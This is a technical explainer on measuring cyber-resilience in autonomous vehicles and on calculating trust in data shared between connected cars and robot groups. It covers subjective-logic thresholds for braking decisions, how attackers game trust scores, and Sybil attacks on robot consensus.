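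*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes experiments with detection and fallback on a small self-driving car. The attacks blinded its depth camera with a laser or altered the files of its object detector. One defence compares a file's digital fingerprint with a stored copy, which could reveal tampering before the car drives any worse, and so before the first drop in the curve. A fingerprint check can't detect a laser, so testers need to report detection times separately for each kind of attack.

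### What to count as function

Fuel efficiency was a convenient measure for the truck, but an officer waiting for supplies would care more about arrival time. With the fan stuck on, the truck might burn more fuel to hold its speed on a flat road. Its fuel-efficiency curve would then fall while its speed curve stayed flat, and both curves would be correct.

The same problem arises when evaluators give different parts of a system different weights. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), which studies computer networks, examines how the drop in resilience changes with the operator's goals and the importance of each service. An online shop depends most on its public web server, whereas a hospital or bank may depend more on its login service. The same attack can therefore cause a small loss for one organisation and a large loss for another.

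Combining several goals into one number adds another choice. The 2023 version of the truck paper uses a weighted average, with weights set by experts. Ellis and colleagues use a root mean square, which squares the scores before averaging them and then takes the square root. Consider two made-up cars with equal weights for navigation and braking:

| | Navigation | Braking | Average | Root mean square |
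|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Car B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Car B has the higher average, but car A has the higher root mean square because squaring gives more weight to high scores. Neither formula is suitable if a car with 20% of its braking ability is unacceptable. Evaluators should set a minimum for braking and reject any car that falls below it, however well it navigates.

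Smoothing the data can also hide brief failures. The Army researchers smoothed their measurements over 72 seconds, which makes sense for fuel efficiency because it fluctuates from moment to moment. But if a car lost its brakes completely for two seconds, a 72-second average would dip by less than 3%. A running median, which the larger truck study used, would not show the failure if the brakes worked normally before and after. Averaging 30 runs can similarly hide a failed run, since one run with no function and 29 perfect ones still average 97%.

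### Harm that the curve misses

An attack can leave the curve flat while damage builds up. If malware kept the truck's fan off instead of on, the engine would save power and might use fuel more efficiently until it overheated. The Army model doesn't allow function above normal or below zero, so it can't represent this early gain. It also can't represent a hijacked truck that drives its cargo to the enemy, which is worse than a truck that doesn't move.

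In *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, Wu and Rodriguez (2026) study a military vehicle that runs its equipment from a battery while the engine is off. An attacker falsifies the battery's charge reading, which the vehicle uses to decide when to switch off less important equipment. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the harm can stay hidden. The battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours, the equipment uses 2 kilowatts in total, and the vehicle switches off half of that load when the reading falls to 30%.

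| Charge reading | Half the load goes off | Battery is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | after 3.5 hours | after 6.5 hours |
| 10 points too high | after 4 hours | after 6 hours |
| 30 points too high | never | after 5 hours |

With the reading 10 points too high, the attacked vehicle supplies more power than a healthy one for half an hour. Its *R*, measured by energy supplied in the first five hours, is 9/8.5, or about 1.06, so the attack appears to have helped. Over seven hours, *R* is exactly 1 because both vehicles drain identical batteries. But the attacked vehicle's essential equipment, perhaps its radio, loses power half an hour early.

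Wu and Rodriguez found a similar pattern in their more detailed model. Small errors in the reading had little effect, medium ones shortened the time the vehicle could operate, and large ones disabled the protection that depends on the reading. They report endurance, service to critical equipment, lost power weighted by priority, exposure to unsafe voltage, and detection delay. In the simplified example, the loss would show up in both endurance and service to critical equipment, though it does not show up in total energy.

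Physical wear is another hidden harm. *A framework to measure the robustness of programs in the unpredictable environment* (2021) analyses refrigerated engines under attacks intended to overstress the equipment. Such an engine could run at full power throughout a test and fail a week later.

Delay can also make recovery less reliable. SeqRec, a method for recovering from attacks on sensors, estimates a vehicle's true state from data logged before the attack and from sensors that still work. According to its developers, the error in these estimates grows while sensors remain compromised, and a slow response may come too late to prevent irreparable damage. Testers can check for the effects of delay by repeating the same attack and letting it run for different periods before the defence begins. They should record engine temperature, true battery charge and actual position with instruments that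 the attack can't reach, and inspect the machine for damage after its performance returns to normal.

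## Calculating trust in data from another machine

A car cannot undo hard braking after a false warning, so it has to judge the data before it acts. A following car has to decide whether the position reported by the car ahead is reliable enough to brake on, even if the report has a valid signature.

5GAA's method for this decision builds on CONNECT, an EU-funded research project on trust between connected vehicles. The car behind calculates an actual trustworthiness level, which is the trust opinion that its current evidence supports. It compares this with a required trustworthiness level, a set of thresholds that engineers derive from the risks when they design the car. The example expresses both levels in subjective logic, a version of probability theory that includes how much evidence supports an estimate.

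### From evidence to a trust opinion

A trust opinion concerns one claim that is either true or false. Here the claim is that the position sensor of the car ahead provides its data with integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the data. The opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which sum to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for the claim and *s* against it,

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*).

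The prior weight *W*, usually 2, determines how much evidence it takes to reduce the uncertainty. A car with no evidence has the opinion (0, 0, 1). With two pieces of evidence for the claim and one against, its opinion is (2/5, 1/5, 2/5).

The projected probability turns an opinion into a single number:

*P* = *b* + *a* × *u*.

The base rate *a* is the probability the car uses before it has any evidence, usually 0.5. In this case *P* is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

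A single probability would not distinguish a lack of evidence from contradictory evidence. *P* is 0.5 both for a car with no evidence and for a car with 49 pieces of evidence on each side, whose opinion is (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). More checks could help the first car, but more checks of the same kind would hardly change the second car's opinion.

Uncertainty in this sense depends only on the amount of evidence, not its quality. If a hacked computer reports 98 passed checks, the formula still gives (0.98, 0, 0.02), which looks almost certain.

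### Attestation as evidence

The car behind uses four checks in the example. One concerns the car ahead as a whole:

- an integrity list, which shows whether the car ahead is running approved software.

The other three concern the sensor data:

- error-detecting codes and sequence numbers, which show whether the data arrived undamaged and in order;
- network traffic records, which show disruptions to the connection;
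- attested execution, which shows whether the programs handling the data ran in isolation from other software.

Attestation is signed evidence from a device about which software it is running. Typically, a protected part of the device, the root of trust, calculates a digital fingerprint of each program as it loads and signs the list of fingerprints. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions. It also sends a fresh random number for the device to sign along with the list, so that an attacker can't reuse a list signed before the device was hacked.

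Approved software can still have flaws or process false inputs. A car with a spoofed positioning receiver could pass all four checks and still report the wrong position. A fingerprint taken at start-up also cannot reveal a later change in memory. 5GAA therefore includes attestation while the car is running, but warns that tracing a program's steps to do this can interfere with safety and availability and give attackers new ways to attack.

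Sending raw evidence to another car takes time and bandwidth, and the evidence may contain sensitive information. 5GAA prefers that cars exchange finished opinions, perhaps with the expression used to calculate them. The receiving car then has to trust both the sender's sensor and its calculation.

### Adding the other car's opinion

The car behind has direct evidence about the sensor from the three data checks. It can also use a referral, which here is the other car's opinion of its own sensor. Before using a referral, it discounts it, giving it less weight the less it trusts the source. The formulas in Müller, Griebel and colleagues (2019), in *Subjective Logic-based Identification of Markov Chains and Its Application to CAV's Safety*, reproduce 5GAA's figures for this step. If *P*ₜ is the projected probability that the source is trustworthy, the discounted opinion is

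*b*′ = *P*ₜ × *b*, *d*′ = *P*ₜ × *d*, *u*′ = 1 − *b*′ − *d*′.

In the example, the integrity check passes, which counts as one piece of evidence in favour of the car ahead. The car behind's opinion of the car ahead is therefore (0.33, 0, 0.67), and *P*ₜ is about 0.67. 5GAA assumes that the car ahead fully trusts its own sensor, with the opinion (1, 0, 0). Discounting this opinion gives (0.66, 0, 0.34), in 5GAA's rounding.

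Fusion then joins the direct opinion and the referral. Cumulative fusion, which assumes that the two are independent, uses

*K* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂,

*b* = (*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁)/*K*, *d* = (*d*₁*u*₂ + *d*₂*u*₁)/*K*, *u* = *u*₁*u*₂/*K*.

Suppose two of the three data checks pass and one fails, so the direct opinion is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Then:

- *K* = 0.4 + 0.34 − 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.604;
- *b* = (0.4 × 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.4)/0.604 = 0.66;
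- *d* = (0.2 × 0.34 + 0 × 0.4)/0.604 = 0.11;
- *u* = 0.4 × 0.34/0.604 = 0.23.

The actual trustworthiness level is therefore (0.66, 0.11, 0.23). The referral has raised *P* from 0.6 to 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.775.

The opinions can be converted back into evidence using *r* = *W* × *b*/*u*, which makes the unrounded referral equivalent to four pieces of evidence for the sensor and none against. A single passed check on the car ahead therefore outweighs all three checks on the data. This happens because the car ahead reports no uncertainty about its sensor. If it reported the less certain opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5), the referral would be worth only one piece of evidence.

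5GAA divides the claim about the sensor into integrity and accuracy and calculates only integrity, so the 0.775 is also not the probability that the car ahead braked, or even that its reported position is right. If accuracy also had a projected probability of 0.775 and were independent of integrity, the probability of both would be 0.775², or about 0.60.

### The level of trust required

The actual trustworthiness level must meet each of the three thresholds in the required level. In 5GAA's worked example, the integrity of sensor data requires at least 0.52 belief, at most 0.175 disbelief and at most 0.4 uncertainty.

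The belief threshold rises with the risk level (1 to 5) from the risk assessment:

belief threshold = baseline + (risk level − 1) × (1 − baseline)/5.

The manufacturer chooses the baseline, which is 0.2 in this example. The worst relevant risk is an attacker spoofing the sensors. This risk has level 3, so the threshold is 0.2 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.52.

The disbelief threshold falls as the possible damage grows. For manipulated sensor data, the analysts rate the impact on safety as severe (1), on money as moderate (0.5), on operation as major (0.75) and on privacy as negligible (0). They give these weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0:

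weighted impact = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0 × 0 = 0.825.

The threshold is 1 minus this, or 0.175.

The uncertainty threshold depends on how rigorous the engineering has to be and how well the car can detect an attack. In the example, the sensors need high assurance and the car has little ability to detect tampering. A table maps this combination to a low acceptance of uncertainty, level 2 of 5. Dividing 2 by 5 gives a threshold of 0.4.

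For the integrity of received messages, the same method gives much looser thresholds of (0.4, 0.70, 0.6). 5GAA justifies this by saying the car relies mainly on its own sensors. Yet 5GAA applies the stricter sensor thresholds to the position of the car ahead, which the car receives in a message. An engineer could plausibly have chosen either set.

### What the car does

5GAA compares five results with the sensor thresholds. A car with simple automatic braking either brakes on the data or does not. One with graded braking can also respond partially:

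| Data checks passed | Integrity check | Actual level | *P* | Simple braking | Graded braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | Passed | (0.66, 0.11, 0.23) | 0.775 | Brakes | Up to 8 m/s² |
| 3 of 3 | Passed | (0.77, 0, 0.22) | 0.88 | Brakes | Up to 4 m/s² |
| 1 of 3 | Passed | (0.43, 0.2, 0.37) | 0.62 | Doesn't brake | Up to 2 m/s² |
| 0 of 3 | Passed | (0.33, 0.3, 0.37) | 0.52 | Doesn't brake | Only tells the driver |
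| 2 of 3 | Failed | (0.2, 0.265, 0.535) | 0.47 | Doesn't brake | Doesn't use the data |

When the car with simple braking doesn't brake, it can still show the information to its driver. It can also brake on what its own sensors detect.

The graded responses in the first two rows look reversed. The car with three passed checks has more belief, no disbelief and slightly less uncertainty, but it brakes half as hard. 5GAA describes the full-braking case as the one with the most trustworthy information, so it probably swapped the two cases by mistake.

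Graded braking softens the effect of a sharp threshold. If trust in the data falls just short of the threshold, the car can slow down while its radar checks the road. But the car may then brake on data that has failed the test, so an attacker who can't trigger an emergency stop could still make it slow down at 2 m/s².

The choice of thresholds matters most in the third row. The triple (0.43, 0.2, 0.37) is acceptable under the looser message thresholds, so the car would brake even though two of the three data checks failed.

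### When a suspect referral raises trust

The last three rows of the table are plain averages of the direct opinion and the referral, not results of the fusion formula that produces the first two. In the failed-check case, for example, the belief of 0.2 is halfway between 0.4 and 0. The discounting formula also would not produce the referral in that case, (0, 0.33, 0.67).

Applying the original formulas to the failed check gives a strange result. The calculation that follows is not 5GAA's. The failed check counts as one piece of evidence against the car ahead, so the car behind's opinion of it is (0, 0.33, 0.67). The projected probability is 0 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.33. Discounting the claim (1, 0, 0) by this amount gives (0.33, 0, 0.67). Fusing that with the direct opinion (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) gives

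(0.50, 0.17, 0.33), with *P* ≈ 0.67.

*P* was 0.60 without any referral. The car behind now has information that the other car's software may be compromised, yet the trust it calculates for that car's sensor has gone up.

The base rate causes this because the formula converts half of the uncertainty of the car behind into trust, even though that car has no belief in the car ahead. A referral from a car that failed the check therefore counts as one piece of evidence for the sensor. An equally confident referral counts as two pieces if nobody has checked the car and four if the car passed. The order is sensible, but none of these referrals can count against the sensor.

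In this case the car still wouldn't brake, because a belief of 0.50 is just below the threshold of 0.52. But with a baseline of 0.15 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.49 and the car would brake on data from a car that had failed its integrity check.

Other ways of discounting avoid the problem. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, describe a standard operator that multiplies the referral by belief in the source and ignores the base rate. They also describe a "naïve" operator under which a source's fully confident claim receives exactly the opinion that the listener has of the source. Combining each with cumulative fusion gives these results for the braking example, with two of three data checks passed:

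| Method of discounting | Integrity check passed | Integrity check failed |
|---|---|---|
| By projected probability | (0.67, 0.11, 0.22), *P* = 0.78 | (0.50, 0.17, 0.33), *P* = 0.67 |
| By belief alone | (0.50, 0.17, 0.33), *P* = 0.67 | (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), *P* = 0.60 |
| Naïve operator | (0.50, 0.17, 0.33), *P* = 0.67 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), *P* = 0.50 |

Only the naïve operator lowers trust after a failed check. But Cerutti and colleagues point out that it produces complete disbelief whenever a source is certain that a claim is false, no matter how little the listener trusts the source. A hacked car could exploit this by reporting with certainty that a genuine warning is false.

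The table also shows that, given the same evidence, the discounting method can determine whether the car brakes. When the integrity check passes, the car brakes if it discounts by projected probability but not if it uses either of the other two methods.

None of the formulas addresses a more basic problem after a failed integrity check, which is that the car ahead produces much of the direct evidence as well as the message. If that car is hacked, it could send false positions with correct error codes and in the right order. A simple rule may be safer than any of these operators. If the integrity check fails, the car would use the message only as a prompt to check more closely with its own sensors.

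### Evidence that overlaps or conflicts

Cumulative fusion treats every source as new information. In the example, both the integrity list and attested execution come from the car ahead and may depend on the same root of trust. An attacker who controls that root of trust could fake both, so two passed checks may provide little more evidence than one.

Repetition can inflate trust in the same way. If the car behind counted each undamaged warning as a separate piece of evidence, one second of warnings would give it ten pieces and the opinion (0.83, 0, 0.17). But all ten come from the same sensor and software, so if one is false, the others probably are too. Counting them as one piece would give (0.33, 0, 0.67).

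One remedy is averaging fusion, which takes the mean of the evidence instead of the sum. In the example, the direct evidence is two pieces for and one against, and the referral counts as four pieces for. Cumulative fusion gives a total of six for and one against, while averaging fusion gives three for and 0.5 against. The averaged opinion is (0.55, 0.09, 0.36), with a *P* of 0.73, and still meets the sensor thresholds.

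*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) uses an operator for partly dependent sources. It splits each source's evidence by a dependence factor λ, averages the dependent parts and adds the independent parts. With λ at 0.5 for both sources, the example gives 4.5 pieces of evidence for and 0.75 against, or (0.62, 0.10, 0.28). The engineer has to choose λ, and the right value rises to 1 if one attacker controls both sources.

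Averaging doesn't fix the failed-check case. If direct evidence of two for and one against is averaged with a referral worth one for, *P* is 0.625, which is still above 0.60.

Contradictory sources cause a different error. Cumulative fusion reduces uncertainty when sources conflict, although 5GAA writes that conflict should increase it. If all three data checks fail and the integrity check passes, the direct opinion is (0, 0.6, 0.4) and the referral is (0.67, 0, 0.33). The fused opinion is (0.44, 0.33, 0.22), which has less uncertainty than either source. 5GAA lists another operator, consensus and compromise fusion, that turns conflict into uncertainty, but doesn't use it in the example.

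A car could also measure the conflict before fusing anything. The measure in Müller, Griebel and colleagues' paper, applied to a claim that is either true or false, is

degree of conflict = |*P*₁ − *P*₂| × (1 − *u*₁) × (1 − *u*₂).

The degree of conflict between two sources is large only when they disagree and both have plenty of evidence. It is |0.2 − 0.83| × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.25, when all three data checks fail, and 0.09 when only one fails. A sudden rise could alert the car to an attack that is hard to see in the fused number.

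### Settings that change the decision

5GAA acknowledges that engineers can set the prior weight, *W*, by rule of thumb and that nobody has settled how to calculate it exactly. The usual value of 2 is a convention that corresponds to starting with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the car behind has only the three data checks and all of them pass, a *W* of 2 gives the opinion (0.6, 0, 0.4), which is exactly on the uncertainty threshold, and the car brakes. Raising *W* to 3 changes the opinion to (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is too uncertain for the car to brake.

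Weighting the checks equally is another simplification. The opinion is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) whichever of the three data checks fails. A failed error-code check may mean only that the radio signal was noisy, and an attacker who alters the data can usually recalculate the code. A failed attestation may mean someone has replaced the software. 5GAA allows engineers to weight the evidence but doesn't supply the weights.

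Small changes elsewhere can reverse the decision in the main example, where two of three data checks and the integrity check pass. Each row changes one setting and leaves the rest alone:

| Change | Effect | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Belief 0.66, disbelief 0.11, uncertainty 0.23 | Yes |
| Analysts rate the risk 4 instead of 3 | Required belief rises to 0.68 | No |
| Analysts count only the impact on safety | Permitted disbelief falls to 0 | No |
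| The other car rates its sensor (0.5, 0, 0.5) | Actual belief falls to 0.50 | No |

A disbelief threshold of zero is especially awkward because one failed check leaves some disbelief, however many other checks pass. The car could not brake on the data until that check was withdrawn or expired. 5GAA arrives at a threshold of zero when it applies the method to missing messages in the most serious case, though it calls that part of its work experimental.

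Protective measures can also count twice. If the analysts use the risk that remains after adding protections such as secure start-up, the risk in the example falls from 3 to 2 and the belief threshold falls from 0.52 to 0.36. The same secure start-up also provides evidence, which raises the actual level. 5GAA argues reasonably that a better-protected system needs less proof, but an engineer who lowers the threshold because of a protection should require evidence that the protection is working, rather than treat that evidence as extra.

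5GAA wants standards for the prior weight, the operators, the sources of evidence and the thresholds. Until they exist, two manufacturers could follow its method correctly and build cars that respond differently to the same message.

### When the situation has changed

Most evidence describes the past, and an attack can make it irrelevant. Müller and colleagues reduce trust over time by multiplying belief and disbelief by a factor slightly below 1 at each step and adding the amount removed to uncertainty. With a factor of 0.95, an opinion with belief 0.6, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.4 becomes (0.36, 0, 0.64) after ten steps. This suits a sensor that wears out slowly, but it would hardly reduce trust in a car that was hacked a second ago.

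A faster method is to discard old evidence when new evidence contradicts it. Müller, Griebel and colleagues did this for the radio link between a car and a roadside computing system. Their program calculates an opinion from each batch of 100 data packets and compares it with the previous one. If the two conflict little, the program fuses them; otherwise, it keeps only the new one. In a simulation with 100,000 packets and two sudden changes, it responded as quickly as a conventional estimate and tracked the link more accurately. The researchers also recorded about 127,400 packets over three hours on a 5G test network. That experiment concerned delays on an ordinary link, not attacks, but a car could use the same method to stop relying on a source whose behaviour suddenly changes.

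Sometimes the surroundings give reason for doubt before any evidence does. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, describe a military analyst who knows a sensor's past failure rate but learns that the sensor is now in territory controlled by the enemy. The enemy may be deceiving it, or may not. The researchers argue that the analyst should then be uncertain about its reports, whatever its record. They set four requirements for combining a record with confidence that it still applies:

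- full confidence leaves the trust opinion unchanged;
- complete distrust of the record produces complete disbelief;
- complete uncertainty about the record produces complete uncertainty;
- belief never rises above what the record supports.

None of the 11 existing operators they examined met all four, so they designed one that does. It takes the level of confidence as an input, and they left deriving that level from the situation to future work. Someone would still have to decide, for example, how much a report of satellite jamming nearby should reduce trust in another car's position.

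### How well the method has been tested

According to 5GAA, the CONNECT project thoroughly validated the use of required trustworthiness levels for security, but their use for safety needs further study. The white paper illustrates the method with chosen inputs but doesn't give the figures a buyer would need, such as how often an attacked car's data met the thresholds or how often a genuine warning didn't meet them.

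Cerutti and colleagues tested discounting and fusion in a simulation. They created networks of 50 software agents, each with its own random probability of telling the truth. One agent explored the network and used referrals from others to estimate the honesty of agents it could not observe directly. Across 12,500 explorations, the researchers compared the agent's estimates with the true probabilities.

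The best new method had a median error of 0.141 in projected probability, compared with 0.144 for the standard method. The gap was much larger when the researchers measured the distance between whole opinions, with 0.415 for the new method and 0.585 for the standard one. But they defined the correct opinion as having no uncertainty, so this measure favours methods that produce less uncertain opinions, which help a car under attack only if their confidence is justified.

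An error of about 0.14 is much larger than the 0.02 difference in belief that can determine whether the car brakes in the braking example, though the two settings are too different to apply the error directly. The simulated agents also lied at random, whereas an attacker can tell the truth until a lie would do the most damage.

A convincing test of the braking car would include both attacked and genuine messages, with the truth recorded independently. Evaluators could then count how often the car braked on false data and how often it ignored a real emergency. They should also check that *P* is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of claims given a projected probability of about 0.8 turn out to be true. If only 50% do when an attacker is present, the car trusts its sources too much, and the engineers need to change the evidence, the formulas or the thresholds.

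## Trust scores in groups of robots and vehicles, and how attackers game them

The method in the previous section is used to assess one claim at a time. Machines that work together for longer can also record each other's behavior and turn that record into a trust score. The score may determine how much distance a car keeps from another, or whether a robot's reports count at all, which gives attackers a reason to target it.

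### Scoring cars at a junction without traffic lights

*Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023) presents a behaviour-based trust score for connected cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. Each car reports its position, speed and acceleration to a roadside computer, the coordinator, which gives it a place in a queue and tells it which cars to keep clear of. An attacker can register fake cars that exist only as messages and use them to hold up traffic or make real cars collide.

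The coordinator checks four things about each car:

- whether the cars that should be able to see it report seeing it;
- whether its reported starting position is consistent;
- whether its reported movement is physically possible;
- whether it keeps to the junction's rules on speed and distance.

Each passed check adds 0.6 to the car's positive evidence *R*. Each failed check adds a much larger amount to its negative evidence *P*, except for a breach of the junction's rules, which adds 1. Before each update, the coordinator multiplies the old evidence by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that it fades. The score is

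trust = *R*/(*R* + *P* + *h*),

where the constant *h* keeps the score low while there is little evidence. If a check involves other cars, the coordinator multiplies its result by their trust scores. A new car starts at 0 and counts as trusted from 0.9.

Suppose γ is 0.95, *h* is 2 and the other cars are fully trusted. A car that passes every check reaches 0.9 after ten rounds and levels off at 0.96. One failed check then has these effects:

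| Failed check | Penalty | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars don't see it | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Starting position | 100 | 0.32 |
| Movement | 50 | 0.48 |
| Junction rules | 1 | 0.94 |

A car that nobody can see loses nearly all its trust at once, but with these settings a car that breaks a distance rule stays trusted until four breaches in a row bring it below 0.9. Ahmad and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always brings a trusted car below the threshold in one step. Here the penalty must be above 5.3, so the published penalty of 1 is too small unless old evidence fades faster. The researchers intend the checks to run every few milliseconds, so four rounds would pass quickly, but an isolated breach would have no consequence.

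When the car ahead has a trust score below 0.9, the coordinator makes the following car also keep a safe distance from the next car ahead, and so on up to the first trusted car. A fake car can then no longer cause the real car behind it to hit the one in front of it. In the simulations, this prevented collisions that the fake cars otherwise caused.

A second paper by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), also uses trust to set how cautiously one car approaches another. In simulations with 30 cars, average travel times were 17% to 20% shorter than with a fixed level of caution, and fuel consumption was 4% to 6% lower. A less cautious fixed level might have narrowed the gap. The largest improvement in the 2023 paper came from having the coordinator move lanes with slow cars to the back of the queue, not from trust scores. This change cut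 average travel times from at least 270 seconds to at most 74.

A scoring system also has to limit the harm from its own mistakes. In the 2024 design, the coordinator classes a car as fake if its score stays below 0.9 and never rises during an observation window. Cars behind may then overtake it, but only if their own cameras detect nothing there. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of safety for real cars that the coordinator wrongly flags, but it holds only if the cameras detect the car. In their simulations of such cases, 95% to 99.96% of runs were free of collisions when the cameras were 85% to 95% accurate.

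### A lie after good conduct

An attacker can earn a high score honestly and then spend it. A simpler score makes this easy to calculate. After *r* true messages and *s* false ones,

score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

This score equals the projected probability in the previous section, with the usual prior weight of 2 and base rate of 0.5. After 98 true messages, the score is 99/100, or 0.99. One lie lowers it to 99/101, or about 0.98. A car that broadcasts ten status messages a second can build up this record in under ten seconds. If the lie is a false braking warning, the car behind may brake before the score changes.

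Letting old evidence fade makes the score react faster. If the receiver multiplies *r* and *s* by 0.9 before adding each new message, a long run of true messages takes *r* to 10 and the score to 11/12, or 0.92. One lie then gives *r* = 9 and *s* = 1, so the score falls to 10/12, or 0.83. But the liar's score also recovers sooner. It takes 16 true messages to get back to 0.90, whereas without fading it would take 99 to return to 0.99.

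An attacker that knows the rule can exploit the score's recovery. If it lies in every tenth message, its score stays between 0.79 and 0.87, so a threshold of 0.75 would never exclude it.

One response is to penalize lies more heavily, as at the junction. If a lie counts as 50 false messages, one lie after 98 true messages lowers the score to 99/150, or 0.66. But an honest car that misreads its sensor once receives the same penalty. Another response is to score routine messages and emergency warnings separately, so that an attacker can't earn trust for its warnings by sending routine messages that nobody has a reason to falsify.

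The observation window at the junction has a similar weakness. The coordinator flags a car only if its score never rises during the window, so a fake car could avoid being flagged by passing all its checks once in each window. It would remain untrusted, so other cars would still keep their distance, but it could continue to hold up the queue.

### Accusers, accomplices and fake identities

Many scoring systems let machines report on one another so that each doesn't have to observe everything itself, but this also allows false accusations. Suppose an honest robot has sent eight true messages and has a score of 9/10, or 0.90. Ten false accusations, each counted as one false message, lower it to 9/20, or 0.45. If each accusation is weighted by the accuser's trust score, and the accusers all have scores of 0.5, the result is 9/15, or 0.60. If the accusers start at 0, as cars at the junction do,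 the robot's score stays at 0.90.

Weighting by trust can also help a misbehaving machine. The junction formula multiplies a check's result by the trust score of every other car involved. If three cars with scores of 0.95 should be able to see a fake car but don't, the fake car's penalty is 1,000 × 0.95³, or about 857. Taken literally, the formula would let an attacker reduce that penalty to zero by adding a second fake car that has a score of 0 and also claims to be within sight. Leaving untrusted cars out of the check would prevent this.

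Accomplices can also support one another's false reports. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) simulated robots that share lists of the objects they see. Two robots support each other if both report an object, and contradict each other if one reports it and the other should see it but doesn't. A neural network uses the pattern of support and contradiction to give each robot and each object an evidence value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.8, for example, adds 0.8 to *r* and 0.2 to *s* in the score above.

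About 85% of the robots in the simulation were honest. The attackers chose which false objects to report and which real ones to leave out. Cautious attackers favoured false objects that their neighbours already seemed to support, while aggressive attackers accepted more contradictions to cause more disruption.

| Method and attackers | Trusted robots that were honest | Honest robots that were trusted | Accepted objects that were real |
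|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores, cautious | 85.1% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Trust scores, cautious | 86.5% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Trust scores, aggressive | 98.8% | 93.8% | 98.3% |

A rough calculation from these averages suggests that about 82% of cautious attackers kept the system's trust, compared with about 7% of aggressive ones. Against cautious attackers, the scores for individual objects worked much better, cutting the share of false objects from 11.7% to 3.0%. A robot's good score is therefore a weak reason to accept everything it reports.

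The network may have done better against aggressive attackers partly because it was trained on scenarios with them but not with cautious ones. It also did well in a more realistic simulation of a warehouse, where two of five robots were attackers. In that simulation, 92.5% of the robots it trusted were honest, and it trusted 92.0% of the honest ones. But no test had attackers making up more than half of the group. When a system judges reports by agreement, a large enough group of attackers can make the honest robots look wrong.

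Attackers can create such a group with a Sybil attack, in which one attacker operates many fake identities. If five honest robots report that a road is clear, an attacker with six fake identities can outvote them. Earlier researchers had shown that Sybil attacks could make Google Maps misjudge traffic. A discredited machine can also use a new identity to reset its score. If newcomers start at 0.5, a machine with a score of 0.2 gains by registering again. A starting score of 0 removes that advantage, but every honest newcomer then has to earn trust before anyone can use its data.

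### Evidence from the radio signal

A Sybil attacker can easily invent names and messages but still has to transmit them from somewhere. In the survey *How Physicality Enables Trust*, Gil, Yemini and colleagues (2023) argue that groups of machines should use such physical evidence. Cy-trust can then come from the signal that carries a message, independently of the message's content.

A radio signal reaches a receiver directly and by bouncing off walls and vehicles. The directions it arrives from, and their relative strengths, form a pattern that depends on where the transmitter is. Signals sent under ten names from one antenna therefore arrive in nearly the same pattern, unlike signals from ten robots in different places. Gil and colleagues cite work that used the direction of arrival to identify Sybil attacks on robots, and work that used distance estimates to resist impersonation. Cameras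 and other sensors can provide similar evidence.

The receiver turns this comparison into a trust observation, a number α from 0 to 1 for each transmission. A value above 0.5 suggests an honest sender, a value below 0.5 suggests a malicious one, and 0.5 carries no information. A single observation is unreliable because of noise and reflections. In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues (2022) simplified the observation to "trusted" or "not trusted". It was "trusted" for 83.5% of honest robots and 16.9% of malicious ones, so it was wrong about one time in six for both groups.

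Repeating the observation separates the two groups. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems*, give each neighbour a running total of α − 0.5 and trust the neighbour as long as the total is not negative. With the figures above, each observation adds 0.335 to an honest robot's total on average and subtracts 0.331 from a malicious robot's. The totals drift apart, while random errors in both directions largely cancel. If μ is the average change, the probability of a wrong classification after *n* observations is at most

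e^(−2μ²*n*).

The actual probabilities are lower than this limit if the errors are independent:

| Observations | Honest robot distrusted | Malicious robot trusted | Upper limit for malicious robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 17% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.07% | 1.3% |

Behaving well to gain trust and then lying doesn't work the same way here. A fake identity that sends only true messages still transmits from the same antenna as the other fake identities, so those messages don't raise its trust score.

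### Agreement despite a malicious majority

Groups of robots often have to agree on a number, such as a heading or speed. In a consensus protocol, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. Suppose three honest robots start with headings of 10°, 20° and 30°. Alone, they would settle on 20°. Now add four malicious robots that always report 90°, and let every robot hear all the others. If the honest robots trust everyone, their first average is 60°, and further rounds pull them towards 90°.

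Many earlier protocols discard extreme values. This works only if the network has enough connections for the number of attackers and every robot knows an upper limit on that number. With four attackers among seven robots, the extreme values may come from the honest robots.

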